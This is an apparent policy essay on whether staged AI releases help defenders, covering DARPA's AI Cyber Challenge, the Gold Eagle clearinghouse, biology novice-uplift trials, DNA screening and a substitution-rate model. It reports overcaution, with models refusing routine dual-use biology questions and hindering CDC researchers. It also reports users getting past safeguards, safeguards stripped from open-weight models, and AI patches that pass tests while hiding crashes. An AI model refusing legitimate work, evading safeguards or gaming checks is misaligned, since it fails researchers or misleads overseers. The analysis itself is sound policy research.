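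The Defender Advantage Fund addresses part of this problem. It gives grants for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The last could save the most labour. For example, a project that moves to a programming language that prevents memory errors should receive far fewer reports of them. But somebody still has to rewrite the program, and credits pay only for the AI's share of that work. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works.

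Commey gives another reason to support many maintainers directly. Adding people can extend coverage to programs, languages and countries that more copies of one AI workflow would not reach.

Governments can pay for services that small organisations share. IAPS recommends grants, training and technical help, along with free services like the scans that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already offers. A utility that uses such a service does not have to recruit its own specialist, although it still has to act on the results.

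Government research money can also fund tools that the market has neglected. ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a programme to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment automatically. It brings together equipment makers, security specialists and hospital IT staff, and one team is building digital twins of whole hospitals for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments should also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to invest before hospitals start ordering. Such a promise costs governments little if no tool meets the standard, but it is not much help to hospitals that need tools this year.

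### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H from 2023 to 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source programs. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, writing most of them by hand so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

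Unlike a bug bounty, the contest rewarded repair more than discovery. A team could earn up to six points for a patch but only two for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Teams could also judge whether reports of flaws were genuine and link each proof to its patch. Points fell by up to half over time, and inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

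DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a set of linked findings. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000 for computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. One team working alone would have cost less, because the seven teams often did the same work. These figures exclude the cost of the specialists who built the systems and the $8.5 million in prizes for the top three teams.

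The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18 of these and 11 patches, all for programs written in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. In this small sample, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found (48%) than of the planted ones (80%).

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find or patch. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of them, and two simple AI agents could between them patch 36 when given proofs of the flaws. Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running when others crashed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in model credits, but five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their credits. Reliable engineering was therefore a bigger constraint for those teams than the supply of AI.

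After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to teams that used their systems to find and fix flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in May 2026 that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and received $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. DARPA had tracked how the teams worked with maintainers, which discouraged teams from reporting flaws without following up.

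Infrastructure companies were slower to take up the technology. Theori, the third-placed team, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had more success with medical devices in a project with the US health department. The teams had published their systems for anyone to use, but a utility still needs the staff and authority to run them.

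### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Automatic patching would save maintainers the most work if they could install the patches without checking them. To test how safe that would be, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents patch the contest's planted flaws, using proofs of those flaws. An automatic check tested whether each patched program still built, passed its tests and no longer failed on the proof. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

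They rejected 20 of 53 patches (38%) from Claude Code and 26 of 57 (46%) from an agent specialised in patching. Some patches hid a crash and left its cause in place. Others blocked one route to the flaw but missed another, or changed what the program did. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but miscoloured the edges of its pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes. The error rate also depended on how teams used their models. In the final, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 79% of Trail of Bits' and 32% of Theori's. The more accurate teams tended to test each patch against several proofs, run a fuzzer on the repaired program or have the model review its own work. Several of the study's authors are at Georgia Tech,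 which was part of Team Atlanta, the winner, so they had an interest in that team's results looking good.

The model calls in the test cost only $341 in total, but checking the patches took two person-weeks. A maintainer with plenty of credits could easily produce more patches than anyone has time to review. A grant that pays for both the patches and a competent reviewer would be more useful than the same amount in credits alone.

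### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July, carries out the June executive order's call for a vulnerability clearinghouse. It is meant to save people from checking the same flaw many times. The Treasury runs it with support from CISA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

A company or researcher reports a software flaw through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Software, including AI, checks the report, removes duplicates and rates how urgent the flaw is. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center can then arrange disclosure with the maker of the flawed software, and the government can tell the operators of affected systems what to do. The last step may help a water utility most, particularly if no patch exists and it must protect itself another way.

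Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security advises on disclosure, says that a good clearinghouse could relieve maintainers by checking reports before they arrive. But she doubts that Gold Eagle has enough analysts, and in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) she warns that the coordination centre lacks the funds for a programme of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months for review, according to the article, and Gold Eagle would then only have moved the backlog from the maintainers to the government.

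Participation is voluntary, and most researchers will continue to report directly to maintainers, so Gold Eagle will not receive their reports or be able to remove the duplicates. Companies may also hesitate to share findings because their legal protection depends on a temporary law. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government did not name the participating companies at launch, though Anthropic had said it would take part.

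A central store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Freedom Bunker's *Treasury Hacked Hours After CIA* (2026) reports that intruders got into some systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. The breach shows that the department in charge is a target, but it does not suggest that anyone stole Gold Eagle's reports, which arrive through a separate platform.

Industry has built similar services: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, and Athena from the software supplier Chainguard. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for a government version and would prefer to rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects to state-run clearinghouses more generally, arguing that they encourage groupthink and let officials see into companies'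 proprietary models. It prefers decentralised disclosure and cites Glasswing as a success.

Many of Glasswing's open-source reports remain unpatched, so it is weak evidence for leaving disclosure entirely to industry. The government has intelligence about foreign hackers, which is a good reason for it to advise on priorities, but not necessarily to set up another channel for reports.

There is still little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said in July that the programme had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said that it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. That report gives no figures for flaws patched, duplicates removed or days saved. In August Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the programme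 had helped.

Gazlay also said that most vulnerabilities can safely go unpatched, and that agencies should focus on systems exposed to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to use. If Gold Eagle can reliably identify those flaws, a short list of them could help a hospital more than a complete list of vulnerabilities.

### The case for resilience

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to support defenders while developers restrict the most dangerous models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more emphasis on supporting defenders. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that policy should mainly build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, limit and recover from harm, and should not depend on stopping capabilities from spreading.

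They argue that a model's safeguards are bound to make mistakes because the model cannot determine whether the user will send a persuasive email to customers or to victims of a fraud. An email filter or a login check acts later in the attack, when there is more evidence of what is happening, and it works whichever model the criminal used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because many people then depend on the same few systems. Broad access lets more defenders use AI, for instance to find flaws before release. Because nobody can forecast AI well, they favour measures that are useful under many forecasts. For example, tested backups help a hospital whether its attacker uses GLM-5.3, a stronger model or no AI at all.

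Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. The rapid arrival of GLM-5.3 limited what secrecy could achieve, and ordinary precautions such as blocking internet access to management pages protected many firewalls from PHP2Shell. But such precautions spread slowly. A health sector that takes 491 days to patch cannot become resilient in a 20-week head start, and releasing every model immediately would give it even less time. Resilience is the better long-term protection, but a delay still helps defenders who use it to make repairs.

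A subsidy for defenders can also help attackers. Blaze News' *FBI, CIA, NSA — now Treasury Department hit with cybersecurity breach* (2026) describes ARTEX, an AI tool originally meant for defence. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026, and attackers adapted it. According to Freedom Bunker, the FBI warned in November that ARTEX let people with little skill attack several targets at once, sometimes gaining privileged access in under three hours. The engineer had withdrawn it in October, but copies continued to spread. Neither report mentions a subsidy, but a grant for a similar tool would carry the same risk if the recipient published it.

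DARPA chose to have all seven finalists publish their systems, which produce patches and proofs that a bug exists. These are less dangerous than finished exploits, though a proof that crashes a program can be the first step towards one. Keeping the systems private would have prevented volunteers from using them, and many attackers would soon have had other tools anyway. The case for publishing is weaker for a tool that carries out whole break-ins, and a funder could reasonably require the recipient to offer such a tool only as a monitored service.

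Credits also tie the recipient to one supplier. A project that builds its scanner around Anthropic's models must pay full price when the credits run out, or rebuild it for another model. It also loses its scanner if the supplier withdraws the model, as happened to Mythos 5's users in June. Zhang and colleagues observed that free access can influence design. The contest gave teams little incentive to develop open models, and only one team used an open model it had trained further. Cash, or credits that work with several suppliers, would give recipients more choice. Funders could also require that tools work with more than one model.

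Public money may also replace private spending instead of adding to it. If a company would have spent $400,000 on an audit anyway, a $1 million grant for it adds at most $600,000 of security work. The risk is greatest with keystone defenders. Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the richest companies in the world and had strong reasons to secure their own products, so free credits may have affected when they searched for flaws more than how much they spent. Anthropic funded those credits, but a government that subsidised the same companies would face the same problem.

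Grants are less likely to displace private money at volunteer projects and poor hospitals, where little was being spent already. For software that large companies depend on, a government could offer to match their contributions. In the example of the library with 1,000 users, $25,000 of public money would cover half the audit, and the companies would each pay only $25.

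## Biology, where defences are slower to build

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software, where a defender who finds a flaw can usually fix it. In biology, defenders can fix fewer of the weaknesses they find. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research that attackers could use will reduce misuse overall. The same question applies to releasing an AI model.

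Publication helps defenders only if they can understand and apply the knowledge. An effective defence must also exist, and it must be cheap and easy enough to spread. Software usually meets these conditions. A patch often takes only weeks to write, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users, although PHP's users were much slower to update. Some viruses do not meet the conditions because vaccines against them are so hard to make, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

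Biology may also lack the saturation that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software, where both sides search so much that defenders cover nearly every flaw. Nobody can patch the human immune system flaw by flaw. A vaccine protects against one pathogen or a group of related ones, and mainly protects the people who receive it.

### What a few months could buy

Biological defences differ a great deal in how closely they resemble a patch:

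| Defence | Time | Main costs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Often weeks to write, longer to install | Maintainers' work | One flaw, on machines that install the patch |
| Vaccine | Slow, and hard to begin before the pathogen is known | Research, trials, manufacture and delivery | One pathogen or a related group, mainly in vaccinated people |
| Stockpiled protective equipment | Immediate if bought beforehand | Purchase, storage and replacement | Many airborne pathogens, for people who wear it |
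| Better indoor air | Slow, building by building | Equipment, energy and maintenance | Many airborne pathogens, in the improved buildings |
| Screening of DNA orders | Quick to update, slow to make universal | Checks by suppliers and delays for customers | Attacks that depend on bought DNA |

Masks and clean air work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, so a government can invest in both before any dangerous model exists. Cleaner air also prevents ordinary infections, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes. But these measures only slow the spread of a disease, and stockpiled masks do not help people who cannot get them.

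Suppose that defenders had a new model seven months before attackers, the upper end of the lag AISI's July study found for open-weight models in hacking. A government could buy masks in that time if factories had spare capacity. Vaccine researchers could use the model to design candidates, but they would not know which pathogen to prepare for, and they would still have to run trials and make the doses. If a full programme of defence took five years (an invented figure), seven months would cover about 12% of it, so in the terms of Landolt and colleagues' game, the attackers' wait would end long before defenders had shipped their patch.

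DNA screening could gain the most, because software does the work of recognising dangerous sequences. Developers could use the restricted model to look for orders that their software misses, then send suppliers an update. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening.

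Getting every supplier to screen takes much longer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups had screening software for suppliers by the mid-2000s. The United States issued a binding policy only in November 2026 and will phase it in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The 20 weeks between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights is about two-fifths of the phase-in alone.

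### How much AI helps novices

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published research is most useful to people who can apply it but could not have discovered it. A state weapons programme may not need it, and a beginner may not be able to use it. A chat model that answers beginners' questions could enable many more people to apply such research, so researchers have tested how much these models help.

AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models'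 safeguards.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices evidently did not make full use of the models' abilities, but this could change as people gain experience or models need less guidance.

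*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how useful they were rather than how well their developers had protected them.

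Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates that would have produced about 31 and 14 successes, respectively. With so few successes, the size of any effect is very uncertain. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

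The partial results are more informative. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% credible interval: 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though the data do not rule out that it gave none. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

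That last finding suggests that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing. If so, better chat models might not help them much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that flawed plans were another cause of failure. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Only 29 of the 56 had started their last attempt with a plan that could work, so fewer had failed at the bench than it first appeared. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general.

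Bad advice from the models accounted for part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do now. It also left out several of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. A new trial with current models would be much more useful than further argument about the old one.

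### Safeguards and the researchers they block

Developers of chat models disagree about how many biology questions their models should refuse. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, such as Fable 5, reject all dual-use biology questions. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to block large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal. *BioTIER* (2026) found that how consistently models refused dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models, so a person refused by one model can often try another.

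The refusals also obstruct people who work on defence. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which two researchers asked several models how a soap-like substance helps laboratories detect microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and the better of their answers matched or beat that of the older Claude Opus 5. The comparison cost $4.59 and covered only one question, but it shows how easily a blocked researcher, or anyone else, can find a substitute.

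*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them on routine research tasks and tasks with a concealed threat. The models refused a significant share of the routine tasks and missed many of the threats. The paper attributes this to refusals depending more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. If that is right, a classifier that assessed the biology could block fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. *BioTIER* supports this, since it found that some models became stricter on high-risk topics without refusing more biology requests in general.

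Vetted access is the other way to reduce the burden. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation, recommends managed access over blanket bans. She points out that scientists already use such a system for human genome data, where privacy is a concern. Deciding which work to approve is difficult. In September Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work on viruses or toxins and had tried to get round its restrictions, but it did not claim that they meant to build weapons. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, the virologist Kristian Andersen replied that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology.

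Many such researchers would pass an identity check. A vetting scheme for biologists would therefore have to assess the project as well as the person, perhaps by relying on approval from the institution's biosafety committee. That would suit a university better than a small company, and it would work badly if the institution were part of a weapons programme.

Biological design tools, which predict or design molecules such as proteins, need separate controls because researchers often run them on their own computers. Google DeepMind limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) discusses extending this approach by having a government identify the riskiest tools, require an assessment of each, and reserve unrestricted access for researchers with relevant expertise.

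A developer can also leave hazardous data, such as information about dangerous pathogens, out of a model's training. This protection remains even when the model's weights are public. Guerra's team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards of open-weight models, but someone who downloads a model cannot simply unlock knowledge it never learned. A skilled user may still be able to add the data through further training, and a model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them.

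### The case for restricting biology longer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers biological weapons the greatest concern because they are so destructive and hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). He argues that few people now have both the skill and the wish to cause mass death, but that if AI gives many malicious people the skill, one of them will eventually use it.

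The slow pace of biological defence strengthens this argument. A staged release for software can end after a few months, once the main partners have repaired their products, but a developer that wanted to give defenders a meaningful head start in biology would have to restrict a dangerous capability for years. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because an epidemic continues to spread after the attacker has stopped, whereas a hospital can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack.

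Sceptics doubt the size of the threat. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare. David Manheim, a researcher quoted there, says this is because most people do not want to commit terrorism. If some people did want to but lacked the skill, the rarity of past attacks is weaker evidence about the future. Nobody knows how many such people there were, so the dispute cannot be settled from the record of past attacks.

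A more practical objection is that much of the capability is already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. It also cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the top tools was therefore both risky and open, but that figure overstates the overlap because the study counted accessibility as part of a tool's potential for misuse.

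Controls on computing power would do little to limit these tools. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that even a fairly small model can design working biological sequences if its developers train it further on detailed biological data. The article describes AI models from Stanford University and the Arc Institute that designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. Such viruses may one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, so banning the method would also hinder medical research.

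The same is happening with chat models. Guerra's team found that several open-weight models were quite comparable to frontier models in biology. Judged by marginal risk, a closed model's refusal to explain something prevents little harm if an open model explains it freely, and the refusal takes up researchers' time. Longer restriction makes more sense for abilities that no open model has yet, such as reliably guiding a novice through a whole project.

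Restrictions on chat models are still useful when design tools are open. A tool that designs a protein is of little use to someone who cannot choose a suitable target, judge the result or make it in a laboratory. A chat model could help with all three, so restricting it still affects the unskilled people who are most likely to need that help.

### Controlling materials instead of models

An attacker with perfect instructions still needs physical materials. Guerra describes a layered defence that restricts information and materials, detects misuse early, and responds fast enough to identify and deter an attacker. She says model safeguards might stop a lone individual but will not slow a sophisticated state programme. Controls on materials, like the email filters that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, work whichever model the attacker used.

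Such controls are convenient to apply to DNA suppliers because far fewer companies sell synthetic DNA than use AI. Under the US policy of 5 November, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do: check orders with screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must block any job that the software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

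The policy's main gap is its coverage, since it applies only in the United States and does not bind privately funded buyers. Suppliers that screen bear a cost that their less careful competitors avoid, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies called for mandatory screening in an open letter, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest here, because stronger checks on materials make preventing misuse less dependent on their own safeguards.

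*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers must screen to sell to the US market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Monrad and colleagues' targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognised a particular dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. The remaining 28% matter less if attackers cannot tell which suppliers they are, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find. A rejected order is riskier for an attacker than a rejected prompt because, under the US policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities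 such as the FBI, and the customer will already have had to prove their identity.

Screening may not stay this useful. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has long championed the method, acknowledge that recent technical advances have weakened it and say they would give it lower priority if it stopped working well. Sentinel Bio is also starting work on laboratories that run experiments for hire and on suppliers of other biological materials. The US policy also depends on NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and no guarantee of enough money, as Drew Endy of Stanford University points out in 王's report.

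Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. The United Kingdom has moved in this direction with its AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines as well as prevent misuse. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If much of the companies' share is access to their models, the lab could face the same imbalance as open-source maintainers, with too few people and clinics to test the many vaccine candidates AI can produce.

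## The three levers compared in one model

A head start helps defenders less where defences are slow to build, as in biology. Its value also depends on how soon attackers find a substitute, which Landolt and colleagues leave out of their game. Commey includes both speeds in one model and compares restricting a dual-use AI model, giving it to selected defenders first, and publishing its weights.

### Actors, policies and rates

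Commey divides the people who might use the capability into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer restricts its model. Opportunistic attackers usually have no substitute, and easy public access increases their number. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that could use the model for protection.

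The developer chooses one of four policies. Under controlled access, it hosts the model and limits who may use it. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone else gets the weights when the window closes. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards (safeguarded open weights) or with very few (minimally restricted open weights).

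Controlled access in the model corresponds to restricted access. The window corresponds to staged release, although Project Glasswing led to a hosted public model with classifiers instead of open weights. Support for defensive adoption, which is not a separate policy in the model, increases how quickly defenders deploy protection and how many organisations they reach.

While the developer restricts its model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute. Commey expresses this as a yearly rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers (about 13 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). Both rates are illustrations, not estimates from data.

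A group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose the attackers' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.5 from rivals' releases, 0.25 from distillation and 0.2 from theft (an invented split). A developer that stopped all distillation and theft would lengthen the attackers' average wait to two years, but no further, because it cannot stop rivals' releases. Each new company that develops advanced AI adds another route the developer cannot close, which is one reason Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on access to weaken.

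The baseline rate may be too low for hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. One case isn't enough to establish a rate, but if the average wait were 20 weeks, the rate would be 2.6 a year, nearly three times Commey's.

### Why restriction can delay defenders more

A state agency may steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a reseller. A volunteer who maintains a software library will probably do none of these, and a hospital is unlikely to have the 64 or more specialised AI chips that Moonshot AI recommends for running Kimi K3. If capable attackers have more routes to a model than defenders do, a restriction meant for attackers can delay defenders for longer than it delays attackers.

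At the baseline rates, attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. Commey proves that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access, averaged over time, exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do. Defenders still find a substitute first about 42% of the time at these rates.

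The same arithmetic gives a reason for restriction, because release increases access most for the least skilled of the three groups of attackers. An opportunistic attacker with no other route has almost no chance of having found a substitute after a year, so release raises that attacker's chance of access by nearly 100 percentage points.

The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. If attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, immediate release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year. Equal access may also be worth more to one side. A model five times as useful for attack as for defence can add more to attackers even when they already have better substitutes.

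In hacking, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders can switch to a substitute model faster. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but an open-weight release reaches both on the same day. Hugging Face, for example, was able to switch to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an incident. But attackers can also get models illegally, and they need less preparation to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, so operators of critical systems adopt them slowly, while attackers can accept an unreliable tool.

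IAPS describes a related danger, the "offensive overhang". If a developer withholds a capability from nearly all defenders while governments and leading companies continue to improve it, an attacker who steals or builds a comparable model will face defenders who have never worked with one. Restriction may prevent many small attacks in the meantime but leave society less prepared for a large one.

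### The chance that defenders finish in time

A head start protects someone only if selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly. Commey gives the probability of this as

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' deployment speed, λ is the sophisticated attackers' substitution rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

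Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means that deployment takes 0.4 years on average, or about 21 weeks. With λ at 0.95 and a window of half a year, the first factor is 0.72 and the second is 0.82, so P is about 0.60. A developer could try to improve this by doubling the window, halving the attackers' rate or helping defenders work twice as fast:

| Original window | No change | Double the window | Halve λ | Double μ |
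|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years (about 5 weeks) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 years | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The best use of effort depends on how long the window already is. With a five-week window, most defenders run out of time before attackers find anything, so slowing the attackers achieves almost nothing, and doubling the window helps nearly as much as doubling the defenders' speed. By the end of a one-year window, either the defenders have finished or the attackers have beaten them in most cases, and a second year adds only 0.02. Slowing the attackers helps more than doubling the window once the window is longer than about 33 weeks.

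Doubling the defenders' speed always improves their odds more than doubling the window does. Doubling the window has the same effect on the odds as keeping the original window and doubling both sides' speed, and defenders do better when only they speed up.

These changes are not equally easy to make. A developer can choose to double a window, though it would lose revenue and its ordinary users would be worse off. To double μ, defenders would have to cut their average deployment time from 21 weeks to about 10, which takes skilled people as well as a better model. Halving λ may be impossible, because rivals' releases alone contribute 0.5 in the invented split above, which is more than half of 0.95.

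If attackers' rate is really 2.6 a year, a half-year window gives defenders a 45% chance of finishing in time, and even an unlimited one gives them only 49%. The odds are worse in the biological case. If a programme of vaccines and cleaner air takes five years on average (μ = 0.2) and λ is 0.95, the chance is 8% with a half-year window and 17% with an unlimited one. Defenders cannot have better than even odds unless they work faster than attackers find substitutes, so a slow defence needs a restriction that attackers cannot get round for years.

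P describes one typical deployment. A late patch adds nothing to P, even though it still prevents later attacks. P also leaves out how many people each deployment protects. A 60% chance of repairing a widely used browser may be worth more than a 90% chance of repairing a program with a hundred users.

The formula also omits opportunistic attackers. Extending the window from one year to two barely changes P, but it keeps the model away from unskilled people for another year. In the baseline, opportunistic misuse reduces welfare by 0.62 units a year under minimally restricted weights, 0.24 under safeguarded weights and 0.02 under controlled access. Extending the window can therefore be worthwhile even after the race with capable attackers is over.

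### Which policy comes out ahead

To compare whole policies, Commey adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Benefits and harms a year away count for about 70% as much as immediate ones. In Commey's formula, a large capability gap in the attackers' favour does disproportionate harm. Sophisticated attackers do 1.24 units of harm a year when only they have the AI model, 0.46 when neither they nor the selected defenders have it, 0.40 when both have it and 0.09 when only the defenders do.

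Before opportunistic misuse is added, the baseline slightly favours defence, because harm is lower when both sides have the model than when neither does. Landolt and colleagues' calibration instead favours attackers, since giving both sides a better model made attacks more frequent. Neither set of numbers comes from observed attacks.

Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access. The scores in this table are for the baseline, and a score closer to zero is better:

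| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy in | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% of combinations | Moderate misuse, and many independent defenders who use the model well |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | Higher misuse, but large benefits from eventual release |
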